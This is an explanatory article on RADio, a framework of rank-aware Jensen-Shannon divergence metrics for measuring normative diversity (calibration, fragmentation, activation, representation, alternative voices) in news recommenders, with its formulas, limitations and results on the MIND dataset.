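# RADio: rank-aware divergence metrics for normative diversity in news recommendation

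## The five kinds of diversity that RADio measures

RADio, short for "Rank-Aware Divergence metrIcs to measure nOrmative diversity", is a framework for measuring the normative diversity of news recommendations. Normative diversity is a concept from democratic theory, judged here by whether recommendations inform people and support their role in a democratic society. Vrijenhoek, Bénédict and colleagues (2022), from the University of Amsterdam and the Dutch broadcaster RTL Nederland, introduced the framework in *RADio*, a paper for the RecSys conference on recommender systems.

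### News recommenders and the usual diversity score

A news recommender is software that ranks candidate articles for a reader to put something the reader will want near the top. News sites use recommenders because nobody can read everything. Vrijenhoek (2026) points out in the doctoral thesis *Building normative diversity into algorithmic news recommendations* that the BBC publishes about 200 items a day, which would take more than three hours to read at a minute each. Some recommenders give every visitor the same list, such as the "related stories" below an article. Others personalise the list based on the content of articles the reader opened before, what similar readers opened, or both.

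Either way the reader tends to get more of the same. Researchers noticed this early, and since 2011 most of them have scored the diversity of a list with a formula that Vrijenhoek credits to Vargas and Castells. It goes by the name of intra-list distance (ILD):

$$\text{ILD}(R) = \frac{2}{|R|\,(|R|-1)} \sum_{k<l} d(i_k, i_l)$$

$R$ is the list, $|R|$ is the number of articles in it, and $d(i_k, i_l)$ is the distance between two of them. The sum runs over every pair, and the fraction in front turns it into an average. If a list has three articles with pairwise distances of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.4, its ILD is 0.7.

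The formula works for films, songs or job candidates as well as for news, because it does not specify $d$. In practice $d$ usually compares the words of two articles. Suppose one list has a match report, a pasta recipe and a celebrity divorce, and another has three pieces on a new asylum law, written by the minister, an opposition leader and a refugee. The first list will probably score higher because its articles share almost no vocabulary, although many editors would call the second more diverse. ILD is also calculated only from the articles in the list. The score would be the same if the reader had seen only football for a month, if the site had published fifty election stories and the list contained none, or if another reader had been shown entirely different news. ILD also doesn't define how much diversity is enough.

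ILD may not even distinguish one system from another. In *RADio*, the longer journal version of the framework, Vrijenhoek, Bénédict and colleagues (2024) computed ILD for four neural recommenders on Microsoft's news data and got scores between 0.984 and 0.990. They explain that comparing words without allowing for synonyms finds little similarity between any two news texts. A list of the most-clicked articles scored noticeably lower, at 0.918, but this shows only that popular articles resemble one another, probably because many are about sport or lifestyle.

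### Four models of what news should do

Which differences matter depends on what one thinks news is for. *On the Democratic Role of News Recommenders* (Helberger, 2019) argued that the media use recommenders to carry out their democratic role, so the theories that scholars use to judge the media should apply to recommenders too. Those theories disagree, so a reader would see different news depending on which one a recommender followed. Suppose parliament is voting on the asylum law, and the reader is a football fan.

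The Liberal model puts individual freedom first. Citizens elect politicians to govern and have no duty to follow the news between elections. A Liberal recommender therefore follows the reader's own tastes in subject, style and difficulty, so a football fan gets football news. Helberger still expects people to hear about crises and, before an election, to learn enough to cast an informed vote, but the general website can provide this instead of the recommender. On this view, a filter bubble, where an algorithm shows people only what already suits them, can even be useful as an "expertise bubble" in which specialists deepen their knowledge. The danger is manipulation, for instance by advertisers or political parties, because the choices are then no longer the reader's own.

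Under the Participatory model, citizens play an active part and must not ignore politics. The fan now finds the asylum vote near the top, perhaps in a short and plain article, while a law student gets a long analysis of the same vote. The articles may differ from person to person, but the topics are the same. The main viewpoints appear roughly in proportion to their weight in society, and the tone should draw people in. Helberger accepts that such a system would nudge someone who spends hours on sport towards political news, and admits that educating is hard to separate from manipulating here.

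Deliberative theorists assume that people form their preferences by encountering opposing arguments, rather than starting with fixed ones. A Deliberative recommender presents the cases for and against the law side by side, gives them equal space and prioritises soberly written articles. Personalisation helps, because a system with some information about a reader's beliefs can pick arguments the reader has not yet encountered. Helberger also suggests showing readers where they stand on the ideological spectrum.

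Critical theorists object that calm, civil debate hides inequality and shuts out people who do not talk that way. A Critical recommender would lead with asylum seekers' own accounts, including angry ones. Helberger only touched on this theory, but *Recommenders with a Mission* (Vrijenhoek, Kaya and colleagues, including Helberger, 2021) developed it into a fourth model. The 2024 article adds that a Critical recommender should not promote hate speech or conspiracy theories, and should treat people with other opinions as adversaries rather than enemies.

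The four models do not cover all of democratic theory. *Algorithmic News Diversity and Democratic Theory*, for example, argues that research on news recommenders relies too heavily on liberal and deliberative thought and neglects agonism, which treats lasting political conflict as a normal part of democracy. The Critical model partly covers agonism.

Vrijenhoek and colleagues do not rank the models. A news organisation has to choose one that fits its mission, and a public broadcaster may well choose differently from a commercial tabloid. Vrijenhoek and colleagues remark that most existing recommenders already fit the Liberal model inadvertently, so an outlet could declare itself Liberal and change nothing. But Helberger adds the condition that recommendations must express what readers really want, and clicks may be a poor guide to that.

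### The five concepts

The 2021 paper derives five concepts from the four models, which later papers call the DART metrics. RADio keeps all five but computes them differently.

Calibration is how closely a reader's recommendations match their preferences, as inferred from what they have read before. If someone's reading history is half football and half politics, well-calibrated recommendations have the same split. Calibration applies to an article's difficulty as well as its topic, since a doctor may want demanding articles on medicine but simple ones on economics.

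Fragmentation is the degree to which different readers get different news events. It is measured over story chains, which are sets of articles about the same event, so two neighbours who read different reports of the asylum vote still share that event. If one gets reports about the vote and a flood while the other gets reports about a celebrity trial and a football transfer, they share no events. Of the five kinds of diversity, fragmentation is closest to the popular idea of the filter bubble.

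Activation concerns the strength of emotion in an article's tone. A report that parliament passed a law by two votes is low in Activation, and a furious column about the same vote is high. Joy counts as much as anger. The measure is based on the assumption that strong feeling in a text moves readers to act. RADio concedes that this is shaky, because anger makes some people act and others turn away.

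Representation measures which viewpoints appear and in what shares. If governing parties get 70 per cent of the political mentions in the pool (all the articles the recommender could have chosen from) but 95 per cent in one reader's list, the list overrepresents them relative to the pool.

Alternative Voices concerns whether the person who holds a viewpoint belongs to a minority or otherwise marginalised group. A law professor and a refugee may oppose the asylum law on identical grounds, so replacing one with the other changes Alternative Voices but not Representation. The 2021 paper notes a weakness in its formulation of the concept, which counts mentions. A refugee whom an article discusses only from the police's point of view therefore counts as much as one who gives an interview.

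The table shows which value of each concept fits each model, according to Vrijenhoek and colleagues (2022). A dash means the concept has no assigned value for that model.

| Concept | Liberal | Participatory | Deliberative | Critical |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calibration, by topic | Low | High | – | – |
| Calibration, by complexity | Low | Low | – | – |
| Fragmentation | High | Low | Low | – |
| Activation | – | Medium | Low | High |
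| Representation | – | Reflective | Equal | Inverse |
| Alternative Voices | – | Medium | – | High |

"High" means high divergence, a large difference between the recommendations and whatever they are compared with, not a better recommendation. In the Participatory column, topic Calibration is "High" because the list should depart from the reader's habits so that the football fan hears about the asylum vote. The cell below it is "Low" because the article about the vote should still match the difficulty that the fan is used to.

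The Representation row gives a target instead of a level. Reflective means that viewpoints appear in the same shares as in the pool, Equal means that each gets the same share, and Inverse means that the pool's shares are reversed, so two parties at 70 and 30 per cent in the pool would get 30 and 70 in the list. In 2021 the authors wanted to build the chosen target first and then measure the distance to it, so that a score near zero was good under every model. In a worked example in 2022 they read the Critical column more loosely, as requiring high divergence from the pool itself. This is a weaker test because divergence doesn't measure the direction in which a list differs from the pool. A list that mentions only the largest party also diverges from the pool, and a list much calmer than the pool can score high on Activation.

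The table differs slightly between versions. In 2021 the Calibration labels were the opposite of those in 2022, and "High" meant a well-calibrated list, whose score is close to zero. The published 2021 table also has "Medium" for Alternative Voices under the Deliberative model, but that cell is empty in 2022 and in the 2020 preprint, *Recommenders with a mission* by Vrijenhoek, Möller and colleagues. In the 2021 text, Fragmentation should be low under the Critical model, but no version of the table includes this.

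### How the 2021 formulas worked, and where they fell short

The 2021 authors adapted each formula from a different corner of the literature. For Calibration they took over a measure that Harald Steck had proposed in 2018. Write $P(c)$ for the share of category $c$ in the reader's history and $Q(c)$ for its share in the recommendations:

$$\text{Calibration} = \sum_c P(c)\,\log\frac{P(c)}{Q(c)}$$

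The result is zero when the shares are identical and grows without limit as a category in the reader's history disappears from the list. For a reader whose history is half politics and half sport, a list with 10 per cent politics scores 0.51 (in natural logarithms), and one with 1 per cent scores 1.61. A small correction to $Q$ prevents division by zero. Because a few extreme readers could still distort an average, RADio used the median over all readers. For Representation, it used the same sum, with viewpoints in place of categories and the pool, or the altered target, in place of the history, but took the average instead of the median.

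Fragmentation compared the ranked lists $R_1$ and $R_2$ of two readers through a measure called rank-biased overlap:

$$\text{Fragmentation} = 1 - (1-s)\sum_{d=1}^{\infty} s^{\,d-1} A_d$$

$A_d$ is the overlap between the two lists down to position $d$, and $s$, a number between 0 and 1, makes each further position count for less. The score runs from 0 for identical lists to 1 for lists with nothing in common. The authors then averaged the score over every pair of readers, which takes a lot of computation because a million readers make about 500 billion pairs.

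For Activation they ran a sentiment tool that rates a text from −1 (very negative) to 1 (very positive), dropped the sign, and compared averages:

$$\text{Activation} = \frac{\text{mean strength in the list} - \text{mean strength in the pool}}{2}$$

The score is half the difference between the list's average and the pool's, so a list averaging 0.6 against a pool averaging 0.4 scores 0.1. A negative score means that the list is calmer than the pool. Both averages lie between 0 and 1, so the score must lie between −0.5 and 0.5, although the authors gave the range as −1 to 1 and repeated it in 2022.

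Alternative Voices was a ratio borrowed from research on fairness. With $n^+$ for mentions of people from minority groups and $n^-$ for mentions of everyone else:

$$\text{Alternative Voices} = \frac{n^+_{\text{list}}\,/\,n^+_{\text{pool}}}{n^-_{\text{list}}\,/\,n^-_{\text{pool}}}$$

If the pool has 100 minority and 900 majority mentions and the list has 2 and 8, the ratio of minority to majority mentions is 2.25 times as high in the list as in the pool, so the score is 2.25. The 2021 text gives the correct formula but mistakenly describes a score above 1 as a surplus of majority voices.

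An editor would have had trouble comparing these five scores. Calibration ranged from zero to infinity, Activation could be negative, and a list that mirrored the pool scored 0 on Activation and 1 on Alternative Voices. The metrics also had no common form, so a newsroom that wanted to measure a sixth concept, such as the balance between local and foreign news, would have had to devise another formula with another scale. Vrijenhoek and colleagues thought that such scores were hard to explain and that news editors would be less likely to adopt them.

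Another gap was that only Fragmentation took rank into account, even though readers look at the top of a list far more than at the bottom. On the other four metrics, a recommender would score the same whether it put the only article quoting a refugee first or tenth, where few people would scroll. The 2021 paper listed this as a limitation and left it for future work. RADio, published in 2022, required a single measure that would serve all five concepts, stay between 0 and 1, and handle both ranked and unranked lists.

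## How a score is computed

RADio scores a list by comparing two distributions of the same feature. The recommendation distribution, $Q$, is how the feature is spread over the recommended articles, for example 60 per cent of party mentions for the governing parties and 40 per cent for the opposition. The context distribution, $P$, is how it is spread over the articles used for comparison, which can be the pool, the reader's own history, or another reader's list. The score is a single number that measures how far apart $P$ and $Q$ are.

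### What the measure had to satisfy

Vrijenhoek and colleagues wanted a distance in the strict mathematical sense. Such a distance is zero only when the two distributions are identical, and it is the same in both directions. It also satisfies the triangle inequality, which means that the distance between two distributions is never more than the sum of their distances from a third. If two lists are each 0.1 from the pool, an editor therefore knows that they are at most 0.2 from each other. Symmetry matters most for Fragmentation, which compares two readers, neither of whom is a natural reference point.

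These conditions were in addition to Vrijenhoek and colleagues' existing requirements that the metrics use a scale from 0 to 1, share a single form and handle ranked lists.

### From KL to Jensen-Shannon divergence

Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which the 2021 metrics already used for Calibration and Representation, was the obvious candidate. It is the sum of $P(x)\log\frac{P(x)}{Q(x)}$ over all categories $x$, and RADio uses base-2 logarithms, so the result is in bits. KL divergence is zero exactly when $P$ and $Q$ match. The related measure cross-entropy can be above zero even when they match, since a 50–50 distribution compared with itself has a cross-entropy of 1 bit.

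KL divergence fails the other tests. It is not symmetric. If the pool splits its mentions equally between two parties and a list splits them 90 to 10, the divergence is 0.74 bits with the pool as $P$ and 0.53 bits with the list as $P$. It also breaks the triangle inequality. The divergence is 0.21 bits from the pool to a third list, split 75 to 25, and 0.13 bits from that list to the 90–10 list. These add up to 0.34 bits, less than the 0.74 bits from the pool directly to the 90–10 list. Like the 2021 Calibration scores, KL divergence has no upper limit.

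Jensen-Shannon (JS) divergence avoids the asymmetry and the missing limit by comparing both distributions with their average, $M$:

$$D_{JS}(P,Q) = \frac{1}{2}\sum_x P(x)\log_2\frac{P(x)}{M(x)} + \frac{1}{2}\sum_x Q(x)\log_2\frac{Q(x)}{M(x)}, \qquad M(x) = \frac{P(x)+Q(x)}{2}$$

Swapping $P$ and $Q$ does not change the value of the expression. The average of $P$ and $Q$ is always at least half of each, so the ratio of either one to the average cannot exceed 2. Since the base-2 logarithm of 2 is 1, the expression cannot exceed 1. It reaches 1 when the two distributions have no category in common.

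JS divergence still breaks the triangle inequality. Suppose one list mentions only party A, another only party B, and a third both equally. The one-party lists are 1 apart, but each is only 0.31 from the mixed list, and those two distances add up to 0.62, which is less than 1. Taking square roots solves the problem because the one-party lists are still 1 apart, while their distances to the mixed list now add up to 0.56 + 0.56 = 1.12. Dominik Endres and Johannes Schindelin proved in 2003 that the root is always a true distance, and RADio relies on their result. Vrijenhoek and colleagues call the root "JS divergence", so the scores they publish under that name are roots. For the pool at 50–50 and the list at 90–10, the JS divergence is 0.147 and the score is its square root, 0.38.

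The square root of JS divergence keeps the main advantage of KL divergence, which is its sensitivity to errors in small categories. Steck chose KL for this reason in *Calibrated Recommendations* (2018), the Netflix paper behind the 2021 Calibration metric. If someone spends 2 per cent of their viewing on a genre, recommending 1 per cent is a worse error than recommending 49 per cent instead of 50, because it halves the genre's share. The JS root preserves that order, giving 0.035 for the first error and 0.008 for the second when there are two categories.

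KL and JS both belong to a family called f-divergences, which share one template:

$$D_f(P,Q) = \sum_x Q(x)\, f\!\left(\frac{P(x)}{Q(x)}\right)$$

The function $f$ turns the ratio $t = P(x)/Q(x)$ into a contribution to the total, and $Q(x)$ weights it. For KL, $f(t) = t\log_2 t$. For JS:

$$f_{JS}(t) = \frac{1}{2}\left[(t+1)\log_2\frac{2}{t+1} + t\log_2 t\right]$$

Both functions are zero at $t = 1$, where the shares are equal. In the 2024 article, Vrijenhoek and colleagues prove that KL and JS fit the template and mention others that do, such as the Hellinger divergence. A newsroom could therefore replace $f$ without changing the rest of the calculation. The root is taken after the sum and is not part of the template.

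### Smoothing, and why KL has an arbitrary ceiling

Zero shares cause trouble in these formulas. If a reader's history contains football and the list has none, KL divides by zero. In the opposite case, where the list adds a topic that the history lacks, that topic contributes nothing to the KL sum. RADio therefore mixes a little of each distribution into the other:

$$\tilde{Q}(x) = (1-\alpha)\,Q(x) + \alpha P(x), \qquad \tilde{P}(x) = (1-\alpha)\,P(x) + \alpha\, Q(x)$$

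The constant $\alpha$ is close to zero. Steck used the same technique with $\alpha = 0.01$, but only on the recommendation side.

If a reader's history is all football and their list is all politics, smoothing gives football a share of $1-\alpha$ in the history and $\alpha$ in the list. The ratio of these shares is almost $1/\alpha$, and the KL divergence is exactly $(1-2\alpha)\log_2\frac{1-\alpha}{\alpha}$, or about $\log_2(1/\alpha)$. Any two distributions with no categories in common give the same value, however many categories they have.

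| $\alpha$ | KL divergence, nothing in common | Square root of JS, nothing in common |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 6.5 bits | 0.959 |
| 0.001 | 9.9 bits | 0.994 |
| 0.0001 | 13.3 bits | 0.999 |

Under KL, the worst possible score depends on $\alpha$, a constant used only to prevent division by zero. Changing $\alpha$ from 0.01 to 0.001 would raise the most extreme readers' scores by half, and so raise the average, even if the recommendations stayed the same. The same change would move the JS root by less than 4 per cent.

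The RADio papers give no value for $\alpha$, but it may be 0.001. In an example run of Vrijenhoek's simplified 2024 codebase, every recommender's highest Calibration score was 0.994, which is what $\alpha = 0.001$ would produce.

### Weighting by rank

So far every article in the list counts equally. To make the measure rank-aware, RADio gives each article a weight that depends on its position and computes shares of weight instead of shares of articles:

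$$Q^*(x) = \frac{\sum_i w_i\,\mathbf{1}[i \in x]}{\sum_i w_i}$$

Here $w_i$ is the weight of article $i$, and $\mathbf{1}[i \in x]$ is 1 if the article falls in category $x$ and 0 otherwise. The asterisk marks a discounted distribution. If all weights are 1, $Q^*$ equals $Q$, so the formula also works for unranked sets.

Vrijenhoek and colleagues considered two sets of weights, taken from standard measures of ranking quality. Mean reciprocal rank (MRR) scores a search engine by one divided by the position of the first useful result, which gives a weight of $1/\text{rank}$. Normalised discounted cumulative gain (NDCG) divides each result's relevance by $\log_2(\text{rank}+1)$ and adds up the results, which gives a weight that falls more slowly down the list. In a list of ten articles, the weight is spread as follows.

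| Position | Share of weight, $1/\text{rank}$ | Share of weight, $1/\log_2(\text{rank}+1)$ |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 34% | 22% |
| 2 | 17% | 14% |
| 3 | 11% | 11% |
| 5 | 7% | 9% |
| 10 | 3% | 6% |

RADio weights articles by $1/\text{rank}$. Vrijenhoek and colleagues argue that visitors to a scrollable news site interact with only a small fraction of a very large collection, and that NDCG is better suited to search, where people with a particular question are more willing to keep scrolling. This reasoning supports a steep discount in general and would justify $1/\text{rank}^2$ equally well. A newsroom with its own data on how far readers scroll could use that data to set the weights.

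An article may also belong to several categories, for instance when it mentions two parties. Recommendation researchers usually split it among them. *Calibrated Recommendations* (Corrêa da Silva and Jannach, 2025), a survey of work that follows Steck, gives the example of a film with four genres, which contributes a quarter to each. RADio's formula, taken literally, counts the article in full under every party, so the shares can add up to more than 1 until a later step rescales them. If the first of two articles mentions parties A and B and the second mentions only B, A gets 33 per cent of the weight if articles are split and 40 per cent if they are counted in full.

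### A worked example

Suppose the pool mentions parties A and B equally often, and the four articles in a list mention A, A, B and B, in that order. Without rank weights, both distributions are 50–50 and the score is 0.

With $1/\text{rank}$, the weights are 1, 0.5, 0.33 and 0.25, which sum to 2.08. Party A holds the first two positions, so it has $1.5/2.08 = 0.72$ of the weight and party B has 0.28. Averaging the list and the pool gives 0.61 for party A and 0.39 for party B. The JS formula then gives 0.037, and its square root, 0.19, is the score. With the NDCG weights, party A has 0.64 of the weight, and the score falls to 0.12.

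Other orders of the same four articles, and a list with a different mix, give these scores:

| List | A's share of weight ($1/\text{rank}$) | Unranked score | Score with $1/\text{rank}$ | Score with NDCG weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, A, B, B | 0.72 | 0 | 0.19 | 0.12 |
| A, B, A, B | 0.64 | 0 | 0.12 | 0.07 |
| A, B, B, A | 0.60 | 0 | 0.09 | 0.05 |
| A, B, B, B | 0.48 | 0.22 | 0.02 | 0.09 |

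No order of two A's and two B's scores zero, because the party in first place always gets more total weight than the other. Under $1/\text{rank}$, the closest match to the pool is the last list, where A has the top article and B has the other three. That is right if readers give the top article about as much attention as the next three together. If they read all four, they see three B's and one A, and the score does not reflect that imbalance.

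### The five metrics in one form

Each DART metric now comes from the same formula. Calibration, for example, is

$$\text{Calibration} = \sum_c Q^*(c \mid R)\; f_{JS}\!\left(\frac{P^*(c \mid H)}{Q^*(c \mid R)}\right)$$

followed by the square root. $R$ is the recommended list, $H$ is the reader's history and $c$ is a category. The other four replace the two distributions with the entries below, where $S$ is the pool and $R^u$ and $R^v$ are the lists of two different readers.

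| Metric | Feature | Context $P$ | Recommendation $Q$ | Discounted by position |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calibration | Topic, or band of reading difficulty | Reader's history, $P^*(c \mid H)$ | $Q^*(c \mid R)$ | Both |
| Fragmentation | News event (story chain) | Another reader's list, $P^*(e \mid R^u)$ | $Q^*(e \mid R^v)$ | Both |
| Activation | Band of emotional strength | Pool, $P(k \mid S)$ | $Q^*(k \mid R)$ | $Q$ only |
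| Representation | Viewpoint, such as a party mentioned | Pool, $P(p \mid S)$ | $Q^*(p \mid R)$ | $Q$ only |
| Alternative Voices | Minority or majority person | Pool, $P(m \mid S)$ | $Q^*(m \mid R)$ | $Q$ only |

In a reading history, the discount gives more weight to articles read more recently. The pool has no discount because it has no natural order. One could sort it by recency, or by popularity over the last hour or week, but Vrijenhoek and colleagues regard that as an editorial decision and leave the pool unsorted.

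RADio now computes Fragmentation by drawing random pairs of readers and averaging their scores, rather than comparing every reader with every other. The order of articles in each list matters here too. If two people each get one article on the asylum vote and one on a flood, but in opposite orders, they score 0.29 even though they have seen the same news. With KL divergence, the result would also depend on which reader came first, so RADio averages the two directions for that variant.

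Activation changes the most in substance. The 2021 formula compared the average of the pool with the average of the list. For example, a pool in which half the articles are perfectly neutral and half are as emotional as the scale allows has an average of 0.5, and so does a list in which every article is moderately emotional, so the old score was 0. RADio compares the whole distributions, which don't overlap, and gives a score of almost 1.

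Alternative Voices loses information in the new form because a divergence doesn't show in which direction the list differs from the pool. In the earlier example, the old ratio of 2.25 showed that the list favoured minority speakers. Ignoring rank, the RADio score is 0.12, but a list that cut their share from the pool's 10 per cent to 3 per cent would score the same.

### Limits of the form

All five scores use a scale from 0 to 1, but the highest and lowest values a list can realistically reach differ between metrics. If minority speakers make up 10 per cent of the pool, a list that leaves them out scores only 0.23. On Fragmentation, 0.23 would mean that two readers get nearly the same news, and two readers with no events in common score close to 1. The lowest possible score also varies. If a reader's history covers fifty topics equally, a list of ten articles can cover at most ten of them,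 so it scores at least 0.78 before any rank discount. Scores are therefore safest to compare between recommenders on the same metric, with the same categories and list length.

The formula also treats all categories as equally different. Vrijenhoek and colleagues give the example of two left-wing parties, which may be closer to each other than a far-left party is to a far-right one. If the pool mentioned only one left-wing party, a list that mentioned only the other would score the same as a list that mentioned only a far-right party. Some measures do account for closeness. Corrêa da Silva and Jannach note that a 2011 forerunner of calibrated recommendation used the Earth Mover's Distance, which is the least movement needed to turn one distribution into the other, counting both how much is moved and how far. That project compared the popularity of items, which has a natural scale. Parties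 have no such scale, so someone would first have to decide how far apart each pair is. Intra-list distance leaves much the same judgement open.

Reading difficulty and emotional strength have a natural scale, but RADio discards it because its formula needs categories. The programmer has to cut the scale into bins, and the choice of where to cut is arbitrary. With ten equal bins between 0 and 1, articles at 0.19 and 0.21 land in different bins and count as no more alike than articles at 0.19 and 0.95. Articles at 0.11 and 0.19 share a bin and count as identical. In 2021 Vrijenhoek and colleagues had suggested that a simple distance might be enough for numerical data such as difficulty. RADio gave up that option to have a single formula, and leaves a better treatment of continuous values to future work.

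The most serious limitation for a measure of democratic diversity is that three of the five metrics compare recommendations with the pool of available articles without assessing the pool itself. If 80 per cent of the party mentions in an outlet's pool are of the government and its recommender keeps that share, Representation is 0, the best possible score for an outlet that wants its recommendations to reflect the pool. The score would not show that the newsroom neglects the opposition.

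As a remedy, Vrijenhoek and colleagues suggest taking $P$ from outside the organisation. It could come from what competitors or state-funded media publish, or from official statistics such as the distribution of political parties in government. The formula stays the same. If the governing parties held 55 per cent of the seats in parliament, the list above would score 0.23 against the seats instead of 0 against the pool. But competitors may overlook the same things, and seat shares leave out any group that has no party, so choosing $P$ is itself a political judgement. Vrijenhoek and colleagues acknowledge that algorithms alone may not solve the problem, and propose that news organisations extend their existing checks on the quality of their journalism to recommendations.

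## What the metrics showed on Microsoft's news data

In 2022, Vrijenhoek and colleagues tested RADio on the Microsoft News Dataset (MIND), a public log of what MSN News showed its visitors and what they clicked. They scored four neural recommenders and two simple baselines on all five DART metrics.

### The dataset and the recommenders

Microsoft released MIND so that researchers could compare news recommenders on the same data. To build the dataset, Wu, Qiao and colleagues (*MIND*, 2020) sampled one million users who had clicked at least five articles between 12 October and 22 November 2019. It contains about 161,000 English articles and 15.8 million homepage visits. For each visit, it records which articles the site displayed, which of them the user clicked and what the user had clicked before.

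In the experiment, the pool for each visit is the list of articles displayed on that visit. Each recommender only reorders this list. MSN's own system had already picked the articles, and Wu and colleagues do not describe how.

The four neural recommenders all learn to predict clicks, but they model articles and readers differently. NRMS models how the words in a text relate to one another, and how the articles a reader has clicked do. LSTUR models a reader's recent interests separately from their long-term ones. NAML processes parts of an article, such as its title, body and category, separately before combining them. NPA weights words and past articles according to the reader's preferences. Of the baselines, "random" shuffles the list and "most popular" sorts it by the number of clicks in the dataset, breaking ties at random.

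### Turning articles into features

MIND labels each article with a category, such as sports or finance, which is enough to calculate topic Calibration. The other metrics need information that MIND lacks, so Vrijenhoek and colleagues downloaded the articles and processed them in five steps.

| Step | Method | Used for |
|---|---|---|
| Reading difficulty | Flesch-Kincaid reading ease score, cut into bins | Calibration, by complexity |
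| Story clustering | Groups articles with similar wording within a moving three-day window | Fragmentation |
| Sentiment | Score from the TextBlob tool, with the plus or minus sign dropped | Activation |
| Finding names | The spaCy tool finds people, organisations and places and counts the mentions | Representation, Alternative Voices |
| Matching names | Approximate matching with Wikidata, a public database, to find politicians and parties | Representation, Alternative Voices |

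Some of these proxies differ greatly from the concepts they stand for. Representation is supposed to measure viewpoints, but the pipeline only counts mentions of political actors, so an article attacking a senator counts the same as one the senator wrote. The matching can also fail to identify a politician. Vrijenhoek later said this might happen when a text says "President Obama" instead of "Barack Obama".

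The proxy for Alternative Voices is the crudest. It counts a person as a minority voice if the pipeline detects the name but cannot link it to a Wikipedia page. A refugee named in an article would usually qualify, but so would a police spokesperson or the owner of a local bakery. If the matching failed, even Barack Obama would count as a minority voice. In the 2024 article, Vrijenhoek and colleagues call the rule "largely oversimplified" and say they could not resolve the question there.

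### The main results

The table below gives the average scores for the top ten articles, using the square root of JS divergence and the $1/\text{rank}$ discount. NDCG measures accuracy, meaning how close to the top a recommender put the articles users clicked. A perfect score is 1. The 2024 article added the ILD column.

| Recommender | Calibration, topic | Calibration, complexity | Fragmentation | Activation | Representation | Alternative Voices | NDCG | ILD |
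|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSTUR | 0.585 | 0.363 | 0.905 | 0.182 | 0.126 | 0.041 | 0.413 | 0.984 |
| NAML | 0.571 | 0.359 | 0.884 | 0.184 | 0.123 | 0.038 | 0.409 | 0.990 |
| NPA | 0.584 | 0.362 | 0.898 | 0.184 | 0.136 | 0.039 | 0.407 | 0.987 |
| NRMS | 0.566 | 0.355 | 0.887 | 0.179 | 0.128 | 0.036 | 0.416 | 0.990 |
| Most popular | 0.653 | 0.348 | 0.892 | 0.195 | 0.127 | 0.034 | 0.275 | 0.918 |
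| Random | 0.664 | 0.398 | 0.944 | 0.272 | 0.258 | 0.070 | 0.295 | – |

The clearest result, in the first column, is that the neural recommenders stay closer to the topics in a reader's history (0.57 to 0.58) than the most-popular (0.65) and random (0.66) baselines do. Systems that learn from reading histories should do this, so the result is a useful check that the metric works. It held when Vrijenhoek ran the simplified 2024 code on a smaller version of MIND, where LSTUR and NRMS scored 0.57 and both baselines about 0.66. These scores are averages, though, and the scores of individual lists overlap a lot. In that run, at least a quarter of LSTUR's lists were further from the reader's history than the median random list was.

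The neural recommenders barely differ from one another. Their largest gap on any diversity metric is 0.021, on Fragmentation. Vrijenhoek and colleagues did not retrain the models with different random seeds, so it is unknown whether such small gaps would remain after retraining.

The neural recommenders' lists still differ. In *Do you MIND?*, Vrijenhoek (2023) measured the overlap between their rankings on a scale where 1 means identical, and got values between 0.61 and 0.75. NRMS put an article from the "news" category first 28 per cent of the time, and LSTUR 22 per cent. An editor would probably care about that difference, but topic Calibration does not show it, because it measures only how far the recommendations are from each reader's history, not which categories account for the distance.

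Most popular scores 0.892 on Fragmentation, about the same as the personalised systems. This is surprisingly high, since a list of the most-clicked articles should give everyone the same news. One reason is that Most popular can only sort the articles that MSN displayed on a particular visit, so two readers whose visits had no articles in common cannot get the same list.

The most popular recommender is also slightly less accurate than the random one. Vrijenhoek and colleagues explain their similar accuracy by the many articles with one click or none, which often force the most popular recommender to choose at random. If so, its other scores should also resemble the random recommender's. They do on topic Calibration, but on Representation it scores 0.127, almost the same as the neural recommenders, while the random recommender scores 0.258.

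On Representation, most popular falls between LSTUR and NRMS, so its lists are about as far from the pool's mix of political actors as theirs are. ILD cannot show this because it ignores the pool, and an editor relying on it alone would single out most popular as the least diverse. Random has no ILD score because ILD was computed at an earlier stage of the pipeline than the one that produced the random lists. This is unfortunate, because the RADio scores stand out most for random.

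### Changing the settings

Vrijenhoek and colleagues then varied the divergence measure, the rank discount and the number of articles scored.

RADio compares JS and KL as divergence measures and prefers JS. On topic Calibration, individual KL scores cluster at the low end with a long tail of high ones, while JS scores spread more evenly around the middle. RADio also reports that JS separates the neural recommenders from the baselines more clearly. This is hard to see in the averages, where the random baseline is 15 per cent above the neural mean on topic Calibration under JS and 41 per cent above it under KL. But the two scales are so different that these percentages are a poor guide to which measure separates the groups better.

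The 2024 article gives the KL scores for a random sample of 35,000 users:

| Recommender | Calibration, topic | Calibration, complexity | Fragmentation | Activation | Representation | Alternative Voices |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSTUR | 2.604 | 1.143 | 7.720 | 0.148 | 0.108 | 0.014 |
| NAML | 2.533 | 1.129 | 7.393 | 0.153 | 0.105 | 0.013 |
| NPA | 2.595 | 1.139 | 7.620 | 0.152 | 0.124 | 0.013 |
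| NRMS | 2.501 | 1.120 | 7.452 | 0.144 | 0.111 | 0.011 |
| Most popular | 2.938 | 1.108 | 7.638 | 0.161 | 0.103 | 0.010 |
| Random | 3.604 | 1.599 | 8.630 | 0.808 | 1.125 | 0.042 |

According to Vrijenhoek and colleagues, KL and JS put the algorithms in the same order on every metric, but their tables show the same order in only four of the six columns. On Fragmentation, the most-popular recommender scores below NPA under JS and above it under KL. On Representation, it has the third-lowest score under JS and the lowest under KL, so an outlet that wanted to mirror the pool would choose NAML under JS and most popular under KL. The gaps are small enough that chance could explain these changes in order, so the choice between those recommenders should not be based on these scores.

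Without the rank discount, LSTUR and most popular have similar distributions of Fragmentation scores. Adding the discount raises LSTUR's scores and leaves those of most popular roughly unchanged. Vrijenhoek and colleagues count this as an advantage because the metric now distinguishes the two. That argument is weak, since nobody knows how much their scores should differ.

To test the effect of the cutoff, they scored LSTUR on the first 1, 2, 5, 10 and 20 articles and on the whole list. The discounted scores settle after about ten articles because articles further down carry so little weight. Scores for 20 articles and for the whole list are nearly the same, which they attribute to MIND rarely offering more than 20 articles per visit. That is difficult to reconcile with Vrijenhoek's later finding of 37 articles per visit on average in one day of the data.

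### Three metrics that measure only the order

Without a rank discount or a cutoff, Activation, Representation and Alternative Voices are zero for every recommender. These metrics compare the recommended list with the pool, and the full list contains the same articles as the pool in a different order, so the two distributions are identical when every position counts equally.

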